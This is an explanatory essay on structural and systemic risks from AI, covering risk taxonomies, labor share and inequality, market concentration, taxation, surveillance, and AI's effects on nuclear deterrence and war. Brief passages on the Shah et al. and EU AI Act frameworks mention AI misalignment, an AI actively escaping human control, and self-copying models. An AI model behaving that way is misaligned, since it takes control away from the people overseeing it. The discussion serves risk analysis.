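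In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, described how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches very skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They grouped risks by the kind of remedy needed, which depends on factors such as whether a person or the AI itself has bad intent. This gave four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment and mistakes are both kinds of accident. In misalignment the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent, on a very broad understanding of "knowingly", while in mistakes it does not know that harm will follow. They stated that the grouping is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

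Their main definition of structural risk is close to the 2019 test. It requires that the harm arise among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. A summary diagram adds that "no single agent is at fault", which matches what Shah had told Krueger the word suggests. The rushed release could meet the main definition without meeting this added condition, because the executives may be at fault even if their restraint would have prevented nothing.

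A later passage adds that the cause must last long enough for people, in principle, to counteract it. This condition fits slow changes, such as people coming to rely on AI for their moral decisions. The flash crash took minutes, so it fits poorly unless one counts the years in which trading firms adopted the programs.

Shah and colleagues put structural risks outside the scope of their paper. They wrote that each such risk often needs its own approach, and that an AI developer can do less about them because they often require new norms or institutions. What counts as a solution may also be a political question. They called the problems serious and left them to future work, though they doubted that every one of their examples would amount to severe harm. They also expected technical research to help indirectly, since regulators can make more use of loosely worded rules if developers know how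 to train models to follow them. The paper excludes mistakes too, because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them.

These limits are reasonable for a paper on technical methods, but they include one route to humans losing control and exclude another. The plan covers an AI that actively escapes control, which counts as misalignment, but not the "gradual loss of control for humanity" that the paper lists as an example of structural risk.

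The international AI safety reports call their third group of risks "systemic", after malicious use and malfunctions. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed six systemic risks: disruption of labor markets, a divide between countries that can develop advanced AI and those that cannot, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. These risks were all meant to come from widespread deployment and go beyond the dangers directly posed by one model's capabilities. Privacy fits poorly, because the examples include a single model leaking its training data, which is a malfunction, and malicious actors using AI to infer secrets about individuals.

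In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept only labor markets from this list and added human autonomy. They had narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel, so the cuts don't mean they thought the other problems had gone away. The section on autonomy covers effects on individuals: weaker critical thinking, too much trust in AI output, and reliance on AI companions. Neither edition has a section on war or nuclear deterrence, the example Dafoe used to introduce the idea in 2018. One likely reason is that both editions cover only general-purpose AI, and a system for finding missiles may be specialized.

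European law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, as Bengio and colleagues warned in a footnote. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition applies however the harm comes about. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions major accidents, deliberate misuse, weapons development, failures of control and models that copy themselves.

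The code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act shows how far this is from the structural idea. It requires providers of the most advanced models always to assess four risks, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks. But the experts who led the drafting stressed, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that a risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the frontier. They expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model is in the most advanced class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts feared that this threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

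Harm from millions of people using ordinary models would therefore not normally qualify, even if it were very large. The Act places these duties on the provider of a particular model, and a provider can test its own model for dangerous capabilities much more easily than it can assess a whole industry's effect on wages or the balance of power.

The classifications therefore put the same events in different categories. The table is based on the assumptions that the company in the rushed release acted recklessly and that its own restraint would have prevented the harm.

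| Classification | What counts as structural or systemic | The rushed release | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible | Willful indifference | Diffusion of responsibility, if many automated companies bring it about together |
| Kilian | Incentives, AI's effects on society, and loops between them | Structural | Structural, if people hand over decisions bit by bit |
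| Shah and colleagues | Harm that changing one person or system would not prevent | Mistake or misalignment | Misalignment if an AI takes control, structural if people lose it gradually |
| Bengio; Bengio and colleagues | Effects of widespread deployment | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale risk specific to the most capable models | Systemic only if the model is at the frontier and the harm is large enough | Systemic |

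Most of these lists of risks do not include competition itself. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of safety as an institutional challenge for risk management, and Shah and colleagues call for common standards to prevent a race to the bottom before turning to what one developer can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a better place for competition, because it separated risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. Competitive pressure fits that description, since it can lead to a rushed release, a careless publication or an unstable arms race. The heading does not appear in the contents of either later edition of the report.

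## Labor displacement, concentrated wealth and political power

The 2018 agenda's sections on domestic politics and the world economy describe how job losses could eventually lead to a different form of government. Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class jobs, and the trends of the time showed that the jobs replacing them paid less. As machines did more of the work, more of a country's income would go to the owners of capital, such as machinery, software and buildings. Because capital is distributed far less equally than the ability to work, inequality would grow. Digital markets would add to it by rewarding a few very large firms. Power could then shift towards the elites, companies and governments with the money and authority to deploy powerful AI.

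AI can displace workers and concentrate wealth and political power even when each system does exactly what its owner wants, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe could list labor displacement and monopoly among their examples of structural risk.

The agenda only hints that governments could then come to depend less on their citizens. Dafoe described this step explicitly in a 2022 handbook chapter. In 2018 he thought questions about domestic politics would matter less if AI with general reasoning ability arrived within ten years, presumably because slow political changes would not have time to build up.

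### Pay and labor's share of income

The *labor share* is the part of national income that people receive for working rather than owning things. Dafoe wrote that it was already falling and expected it to keep shrinking as AI approached human level. He cited *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, in which the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) worked out what happens when a machine can do anything a worker can.

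In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is ordinary capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Human and machine labor are added together, so employers don't care which they get. Suppose that 100 people and 100 units of capital produce 100 units of output, of which the people earn 60. If the economy follows the textbook function Y = K^0.4 × (H + M)^0.6, one extra machine worker raises output by about 0.6, all of which goes to the machine's owner. But because labor is now slightly less scarce, the 100 people together lose about 0.24, and the owners of ordinary capital gain about 0.24 without doing anything to earn it. Korinek and Stiglitz proved that, for a small addition of machine labor, this loss and gain cancel out under any function in which doubling all the inputs doubles the output.

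With 100 machine workers and no new capital, the people's income falls to about 45. Higher returns then encourage investors to build more capital. Once capital has doubled, output is 200 and the people earn 60 again, but that is now 30% of the total. If machine labor and capital keep growing together, the human share approaches zero while the wage stays the same. Korinek and Stiglitz thought this "would not be too bad for workers" who cared only about their absolute income.

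The outcome is worse if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Its owners then collect the gains, and real wages fall. Even if wages don't fall, rich landowners may outbid workers for homes near the city center, leaving workers with longer commutes.

Machines are not perfect substitutes for people in most jobs, and the result depends heavily on how close they come. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity measures how readily firms switch between labor and capital when their relative price changes. In a competitive market, labor's share is then

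(1−α)L^ρ / (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)

where L is labor, K is capital, α is the weight of capital in production, and the elasticity equals 1/(1−ρ). A higher ρ means that machines replace people more easily. Take α = 0.4 and L = 1, and let K grow from 1 to 100. Labor's share starts at 60% whatever the value of ρ.

| ρ | How easily machines replace people | Labor's share when K = 100 | Wage compared with the start | Output lost if everyone stops working |
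|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfectly | 1.5% | Unchanged | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | Easily | 13% | 4.6 times | 24% |
| Close to 0 | Moderately | 60% | 6.3 times | Nearly all |
| −1 | With difficulty | 99% | 2.7 times | All |

With ρ = 0.5, labor's share of income falls from 60% to about 13%, yet wages rise 4.6-fold because output rises 21-fold. With ρ = −1, labor receives about 99% of income, but wages rise only 2.7-fold because extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them. Wages rise more in the first case, so a falling labor share is weak evidence that workers are getting poorer.

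It is a better guide to workers' bargaining power. The last column shows how much a general strike would reduce output. With ρ = 0.5, the reduction falls from 84% at the start to 24% once the machines have multiplied. An employer or government then has much less reason to give in, although the strikers are nearly five times as rich as before. The formula treats all labor as alike, so it does not account for small groups, such as power station operators, who could still bring an economy to a halt.

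Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that the fall might slow as wages become a smaller part of costs, because inventors would then gain less from saving labor and more from saving capital. They doubted that this would always be enough, since saving the remaining wages might still justify inventing a full replacement for workers.

### Evidence on jobs

Early forecasts of job losses were often dramatic. Korinek and Stiglitz cited Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Dafoe quoted Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who suspected that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century if existing trends continued. Summers was extrapolating a trend that began long before modern AI, and Frey and Osborne were judging what machines might be able to do, not whether employers would choose to use them.

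Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used data from the largest US payroll company to track employment by age and occupation after generative AI came into wide use. After controlling for firm-wide changes, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employers adjusted more by employing fewer young people than by paying them less.

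*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that adopting chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 AI-exposed occupations it studied in Denmark, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for workers who adopted chatbots and those who did not. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

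Both results could be right, because firms could respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners while leaving existing workers' pay unchanged. The countries also differ, and the American study can't fully separate AI from other reasons for weak hiring, though its result held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms. The studies support the claim that AI can replace some junior workers, but they fall far short of showing the economy-wide displacement feared in the agenda. Neither measures labor's share of income. They also mostly concern chatbots that help with parts of a job, so they are a poor guide to the effects of agents that can do a whole job.

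### A few very large firms

Dafoe's second source of inequality, market concentration, would operate even if nobody lost a job. He pointed out that Google was effectively the only search engine, Facebook the only social network and Amazon the only online marketplace. An AI service costs a great deal to develop but very little to provide to one more user, so the biggest firm has the lowest costs per user. It also collects the most data, which it can use to improve the service and attract more customers.

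Korinek and Stiglitz added a reason why high profits may not attract rivals. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion developing a system that costs almost nothing to run. A competitor could build an equally good one for the same amount, but it knows that the first company would then cut its price to almost nothing and neither would earn back its investment. So the competitor stays out, and the first company can keep charging a high price. Its income includes *innovator rents*, the two economists' term for earnings beyond what the innovation cost.

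The growth of large firms can also lower labor's share of income without automation. If two firms have equal income, and one pays 70% of it to workers while the other pays 30%, labor's share across both is 50%. If the second firm grows until it earns 90% of their combined income, labor's share falls to 34%, even though neither firm has changed the percentage it pays workers. Citing work by Dorn and colleagues, Dafoe considered the growth of such "superstar firms" a plausible cause of the decline in labor's share.

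In 2022 he gave more weight to forces that counter the concentration of wealth. Competitors can copy software and hire away people who know how it works, and sometimes just learning that something is possible helps them catch up. Many digital services are free, and he estimated that they are plausibly worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to someone with a smartphone. A billionaire uses much the same maps, films and social networks as a person on a median wage. Free services narrow the gap in what people can enjoy, but they don't give users any influence over the companies that make them.

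The leading firms can also change. In 2017, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that as few as seven companies seemed to have AI capabilities far beyond everyone else's: Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Baidu. His essay, Calo (2017), *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, mentions OpenAI only in a footnote, as a well-funded non-profit trying to make AI more widely available. OpenAI later became one of the leading commercial developers. Newcomers can evidently join the leaders, but the cost of doing so means that a market can remain concentrated even when its leading firms change.

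### Taxing the winners

If AI makes a country richer, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Korinek and Stiglitz argued that this would be more than charity, because people who could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors would choose a contract under which the winners paid the losers. No such insurance market exists, so taxes and benefits can partly substitute for it.

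They were fairly optimistic about the economics. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, and a tax on an unexpected gain to existing capital does not discourage work already done. They suggested that Bill Gates would hardly have worked less if the government had told him in advance that it would take half of everything he earned above $10 billion. They acknowledged that taxing windfalls is difficult in practice because the government has to distinguish old capital from new investment, which a tax could deter.

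Redistributing the gains from innovation is politically difficult. Innovators as a group might be wise to share their gains, because workers who lose out have good reason to oppose the technology. But each innovator adds little to economy-wide inequality and saves a lot by avoiding tax, so sharing the gains is another collective action problem. Korinek and Stiglitz warned that in a political system dominated by money, increasingly rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution. They left a full analysis of the politics to others.

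Dafoe raised the same problem between countries. If a government taxes AI companies to support displaced workers, the companies may move to a country with lower taxes. Other governments therefore have a reason to cut their taxes, and each cut puts pressure on the rest. He asked whether countries could negotiate and enforce a global tax, and whether they would need one, since AI businesses might depend too much on local people, customers or infrastructure to leave easily. Taxes on software profits are much more exposed to this problem than taxes on land, because land cannot be moved.

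Calo pointed out that governments would need new revenue just to keep going, because they rely heavily on income tax and machines don't pay any. When someone proposed in the 1980s that robots should pay it, the US Treasury replied that "inanimate objects are not required to file income tax returns". Bill Gates has supported a robot tax, while opponents call it a penalty on innovation. The choice of what to tax also affects the balance of power within a country. If a government collects most of its money from a few companies instead of millions of workers, it has to worry mainly about those companies and less about whether workers earn and comply.

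### Rulers who need fewer people

Dafoe put "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Surveillance was one route to it, since search queries, emails, location records and face recognition might soon reveal what people do, whom they know and what they intend. A state could then find and disrupt an opposition group before it became dangerous. Better lie detection and automated persuasion would help the state further.

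Autonomous weapons would remove an older protection, which is that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A ruler who wants to put down a protest by force normally needs officers and soldiers, who may refuse, warn the protesters or change sides. The ruler has to take this into account before giving the order. Dafoe noted that the need for their consent has historically been one of the checks on leaders, and in 2022 he gave the example of officers who might object to shooting civilians. Because a weapon that reliably obeys its commander removes this check, it is more dangerous to protesters than one that sometimes fails.

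Using these weapons on a crowd would be misuse, but they have a structural effect even if nobody fires them. Protesters and officers both know that the ruler no longer needs the officers' help, which weakens their bargaining position. The ruler still depends on the people who build, maintain and direct the weapons, but that group may be much smaller than an army and easier to watch or reward.

Dafoe's 2022 chapter suggested that people may have become freer and better off after the industrial revolution partly because machines made their work more valuable. National power came to depend on an educated, free and supportive population. If AI replaces more work than it assists, and governments need less support from their citizens, this two-hundred-year trend toward freedom and prosperity could end. Korinek and Stiglitz had made a narrower argument about schools. Industrialists had an interest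 in publicly funded education because they needed skilled workers, but the owners of sufficiently capable machines may see no reason to pay for it.

This explanation of the past is the weakest part of the argument. Dafoe said only that the growth of liberty "may be attributable" to the value of labor. Ideas, wars and political movements could also explain it, and institutions built for one reason can last for others. People who lose their economic importance can keep their votes, and there was evidence by 2018 that they would use them. The agenda cites Thewissen and Rueda, who found in surveys from 17 European countries that people in more automatable jobs were more likely to support redistribution. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig linked exposure to automation with support for nationalist and radical-right parties in 15 European democracies. These findings are correlations, but they suggest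 that displaced workers may put strong pressure on a democracy before they lose influence over it.

AI could also help citizens. Dafoe imagined personal advisers that would make politics easier to follow, and software that would help scattered people act together, such as by letting a voter promise to support a third-party candidate only if 40% of the electorate did the same. Encryption techniques might let the police search data for signs of crime without seeing anyone's private records. He cautioned that useful personal advisers might require AI close to human level and so arrive relatively late. Much surveillance technology already existed, which could give governments a head start.

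### Labor and power in other agendas

Researchers outside the Oxford group discussed many of the same problems without calling them structural. Calo made "privacy and power" and "taxation and displacement of labor" two of the five main topics of his essay. He also distrusted voluntary codes of ethics, because the few companies that dominated AI could ignore them without penalty. He warned that a government without its own experts must either trust what self-interested private firms tell it or fail to act.

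But Calo did not connect these concerns with threats to humanity as a whole, which he thought AI did not pose in the foreseeable future. He considered three ways AI might threaten humanity: a machine that wants to kill people, a machine that kills them by accident while pursuing another goal, and a malicious person who uses AI as a weapon. These three scenarios are close to the division into accidents and misuse. They leave out the possibility that the shifts in work and power he had described a few pages earlier might become severe enough to threaten humanity.

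The AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, began with people already affected by AI. In *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) put labor and automation first among four areas, ahead of bias, rights and governance, and included a section on inequality and redistribution. According to a summary by DataEthics, they were also concerned with the balance of power at work. An employer who uses software to set shifts and monitor staff can gain power over them without replacing anyone. The 2018 agenda largely misses this effect because it focuses on displaced workers. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) warned that AI-assisted surveillance was increasing the potential for centralized control and oppression.

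*Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Nuffield Foundation-funded roadmap by Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, organized the subject around conflicts between values. One conflict was between using automation to make life more convenient and protecting people's dignity and sense of fulfillment. This approach is useful when a society has to decide what it wants, but the structural perspective is more useful when people already agree on what they want and competition prevents them from achieving it.

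In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) looked much further into the future and assumed that cheap machines could do almost all human work, except where customers specifically wanted something made by a person. They asked how anyone's existing view of equality should change in such a world, whether that person cared about equality a lot or very little, but did not try to settle how equal a society should be. They also extended the race to the bottom to artificial minds, because a country that protected digital workers from mistreatment might lose business to one that did not.

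The 2018 agenda drew on an earlier version of this work to suggest that it may be easier to agree on sharing the wealth from AI before anyone knows who will have it. A founder with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a trillion dollars gives up little by promising most of it away, and would still be enormously rich after keeping the promise. This is similar to the insurance contract that Korinek and Stiglitz imagined, and it has the same weakness. They observed that by the time people can describe a technology clearly enough to insure against it, the risk is already visible and the insurance is expensive. Similarly, a company that expects to be one of the winners has much more to lose by making the promise than it did when its chances looked remote.

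## Shifts of military power and the risk of war

AI can change how much power governments have over one another, as well as over their own citizens. The 2018 agenda listed war between great powers, possibly nuclear, as the second of its catastrophic risks, and said such a war might be "preventive, inadvertent, or unmanageable". Dafoe thought AI could tempt a state to attack by giving a large advantage to whoever struck first, by shifting power towards a rival, or by creating new means of destruction. It could also make crises escalate faster than people could manage. All of this could happen even if the AI systems worked correctly and no government wanted war for its own sake.

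### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike forces*, the weapons that could survive a surprise attack and hit back. Missiles in fixed silos became much more vulnerable when warheads became accurate enough to destroy them, so the nuclear powers came to rely on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail. These are safe as long as an enemy can't find them. AI could help find them by picking out launchers in images and combining the results with data from other sensors. A government that fears its hidden missiles will soon be visible has a reason to use them early in a crisis, and a rival that expects this has a reason to strike even earlier.

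Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, studied this danger through three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, held in May and June 2017. Each had 15 to 19 participants, including nuclear specialists and people working on AI. The first group started from four imagined futures, such as one in which Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to drive back an Indian invasion, and asked which uses of AI would interest the nuclear powers. The second discussed whether AI could track an enemy's launchers. The third included officials from the Pentagon and the State Department, who considered what governments could do about the danger.

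The participants agreed that AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability by 2040, but not on how. In the second workshop, a subgroup made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could find the launchers. Another subgroup, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed, arguing that most machine learning is easy to fool, so a state could disguise its launchers by feeding misleading inputs to the enemy's software. Geist and Lohn called people who stressed this weakness "Subversionists". "Complacents" thought finding the launchers was too hard even for advanced AI, and "Alarmists" thought even a system that barely worked would be dangerous.

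Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, it can drive away while the missile is in flight. At 60 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometers, compared with about 28 square kilometers after three minutes. In an earlier RAND model that included such limits, an attacker with a missile flight time of ten minutes would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to be confident of destroying a single launcher. Nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would take only one or two warheads, and at flight times of a few minutes even conventional weapons might work.

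The attacker would therefore need to move weapons close to the launchers as well as improve its software. The other side would probably notice these weapons and might conclude that it had to fire its missiles before losing them. Arms control could help, because governments can check where a rival bases its weapons much more easily than what its software can do. Geist and Lohn suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers. Their calculation covers only launchers on land, and a country whose submarines stayed hidden could still retaliate.

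They put more weight on what rivals believe than on what the technology can do. A tracking system can cause a crisis if a rival merely thinks it works, and one that almost works may be more dangerous than one that does. They saw signs of this already in Russia, which had planned to give up large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones but was building a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because its leaders no longer trusted the mobile ones to survive. Since a silo would probably not survive a first strike either, Russia would be under pressure to launch while an attack was still under way. That policy is dangerous if the warning is false, as it was in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American attack.

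Deterrence is also harder to keep stable with nine nuclear-armed states than it was during the Cold War, when most of them had the same main enemy. The United States wants to be able to find the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power. Russia and China fear that the technology for doing so would eventually work against them, and an American promise to use it only against the minor power would not reassure them much.

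Workshops like these are a good way to collect arguments, but the opinions of about 50 participants, some of them RAND's own researchers, are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2040. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that their AI specialists were probably more interested in safety than most people in the field, so the complacent view may have had too few defenders. They also described ways AI could help. Better early warning would make false alarms rarer, and better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. The participants expected the greatest danger just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood how reliable it was.

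### Fighting before the balance shifts

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may still fail to reach one. One reason he gave was the *commitment problem*, in which a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to be generous later, so a rival that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now.

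Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 1 in total, with 10% of that value coming from holding it now and 90% from holding it in the future. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but only 0.3 once B has introduced AI throughout its armed forces. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the territory permanently. If A attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

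If A waits, the most B can offer today is the whole territory. Later, B could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it will not settle for less, and A will get at most 0.4. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 to A. A attacks, even though its only grievance is that B is about to become stronger.

A better deal would give A everything now and 60% later. A would get 0.64 and B would get 0.36, while a war now would leave B with only 0.2. B would gladly promise this, but A knows that once B is stronger, B can do better by breaking the promise.

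The example assumes that both countries know the odds, care only about the average outcome and can divide the territory however they like. It also assumes that nobody can enforce an agreement between them and that B will grow stronger whatever they agree. The result depends heavily on the numbers:

- **The size of the shift.** If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting would be worth up to 0.64 and A would not attack.
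- **The cost of war.** If a war cost each side more than about 0.17, A would prefer peace even with the original shift. Nuclear war costs far more than that, so a nuclear power has this motive to attack another only if it believes it can destroy the other's missiles first or keep the war from becoming nuclear. Better tracking of launchers could make preventive war more tempting in this way.
- **A's confidence in its forecast.** If A thinks there is only an even chance that the shift will happen, and that its odds will otherwise stay at 0.7, waiting is again worth up to 0.64. A attacks only if it is at least 61% sure of the shift. A mistaken forecast has the same effect as a correct one.

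It is unclear whether AI will produce shifts this large and predictable. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), compared AI more to the combustion engine or electricity, which armed forces can put to many uses, than to any particular weapon. He pointed out that militaries had barely begun to decide how to adopt it. An advantage that depends on reorganizing an army will probably develop slowly and be hard to forecast, both of which make a preventive attack less attractive. Dafoe took the possibility of faster change more seriously. In 2018 he suggested that several new capabilities might arrive together and transform the balance of power, and that even a widespread belief in AI's military potential could draw governments into a massively funded race.

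A state that fears being overtaken can also sabotage its rival instead of going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state making an aggressive bid to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb data centers. The three thought that fear of sabotage could deter such bids, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

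In the example, sabotage would let A delay the shift with much smaller losses than a war. But this would also make A more willing to try it, and B might not see an attack on its data centers as limited. Deterrence of this kind also requires each country to know roughly how much progress the other has made. If A overestimates B's progress, it may attack a project that was no threat.

### More investment on both sides

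Whether states feel safe also depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. This differs from the advantage of striking first, the main problem with vulnerable missiles. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier, because each state has more to fear from its neighbor's army. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides invest more. This question matters for AI because software is cheap to copy and run in large numbers.

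One model in this research describes an invasion across a border with ten crossings, each with room for one division. To break through at a crossing, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there. If each side has two divisions, the defender has to cover every crossing with a fifth of a division, while the attacker can send a full division to each of two crossings. After losses, the equivalent of 1.2 divisions gets through. If each side has five divisions, the defender has half a division at every crossing. The attacker still can't fit more than one division at a crossing, which is now exactly twice the defending force, so nothing gets through.

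Their second model is about *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if both find all 100, there are none left. More investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe called "OD-scaling".

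In both models, the defender leaves gaps at low levels of investment, and more resources help the attacker exploit them. As investment grows, the defender can eventually cover every gap. This happens only if fully covering a point is enough to stop an attack there and the defender has enough resources to cover every point.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles will get through, so 25 will get through if 100 are fired and 250 if 1,000 are fired. Surrounding the ship with a wall of interceptors would not solve this, because they would get in one another's way. More missiles on both sides therefore favor the attacker at every level. If this also holds for long-range nuclear missiles, it is reassuring in one respect, because a country would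 find it harder to attack first and then shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation. Garfinkel and Dafoe were far from certain, but thought drone swarms might behave differently because drones can hover and coordinate.

Cyber operations are the most pressing case. When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, human testers still found flaws that automated tools missed. AI systems have since become very good at finding flaws, so attackers and defenders are both quickly becoming more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected attackers to benefit in the short run, except possibly when both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the long run, the defender should win if it can find most of the flaws in its software faster than programmers add new ones.

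The formula leaves out repairs, since it counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated security systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, but fixed only 43. Users also have to install each fix, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it until they do. The period that favors attackers could therefore last longer than the model implies.

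Garfinkel and Dafoe drew no conclusion about whether any of this makes war more likely, because scholars still disagree about how the offense-defense balance affects war. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe challenged the usual view that states are worse off the easier it is to attack. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because cheap defenses keep the peace. They do worst when neither attack nor defense has a large advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. If this is right, a shift from attack towards defense could make states worse off before it makes them better off. But the result depends on quick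 wars being less destructive, which is a poor assumption for nuclear weapons.

### Decisions at machine speed

In the first two routes to war, people still decide to attack, even if they feel they have little choice. AI could also shorten the time available so much that nobody really decides. A government might accept this because waiting for an officer's decision may mean losing to a faster weapon, as Bob Work's remark about adversaries "operating at machine speed" suggests.

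Two navies whose software answers every hostile move with a slightly stronger one might go from jamming a radar to firing missiles in ten steps. If an officer took an hour to approve each step, the two governments would have ten hours to call each other, but if the software took a second, they would have only ten seconds. Both programs would do what their owners told them to do, but neither owner would have chosen the resulting sequence. Either navy could slow it down by requiring officers to approve its own steps, but it would risk losing ships while they decided.

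Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. Dafoe adopted the term in his 2022 chapter. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre noted that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. He thought letting machines run the battlefield had clear competitive advantages but could have catastrophic effects.

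The comparison with finance is useful partly for the differences it reveals. Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that stop trading for everyone at once when prices fall too fast, but no institution can stop two armies this way. However, two armies know more about each other than thousands of anonymous traders do, and with only two sides involved, their governments could agree on limits in advance. No flash war has occurred, so the case for expecting one rests on this analogy and on the incentive that Work described.

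In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, expected complex, opaque and novel technologies to lead to accidents, "emergent effects" and sabotage. These technologies included AI, autonomous systems and engineered organisms. As a result, he wrote, "the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions and in a number of ways. He was describing repeated failures that US military and intelligence agencies could sometimes contain, not a single event in which humanity permanently loses control to machines.

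Of Danzig's three causes, only emergent effects are structural in the sense of the 2019 article. An accident involves a system going wrong and sabotage involves an enemy, but an emergent effect can come from the interaction of systems that each work as intended, like the programs of the two navies. Dafoe also wrote of "emergent risks" in the 2018 agenda, where he thanked Danzig for his help.

Danzig also argued that military superiority does not solve the problem, because it can deter attacks but not accidents. New technology spreads quickly to other countries, which may spend less on safety, and a virus or AI system that one of them releases by mistake can harm everyone else. Each American advance may therefore add to the dangers Americans face. His report includes a checklist for new programs, written by Jason Matheny, then head of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The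 questions on it are whether the United States would regret inventing something if a rival stole or copied it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the program.

The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person has to approve the use of force. Danzig thought this had little benefit, and less over time. Commanders rarely see the enemy themselves, he explained in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018). They see screens on which software has already combined data from radar, satellites and drones, so they can't check the software independently. If a program wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, a person could approve retaliation against the wrong country.

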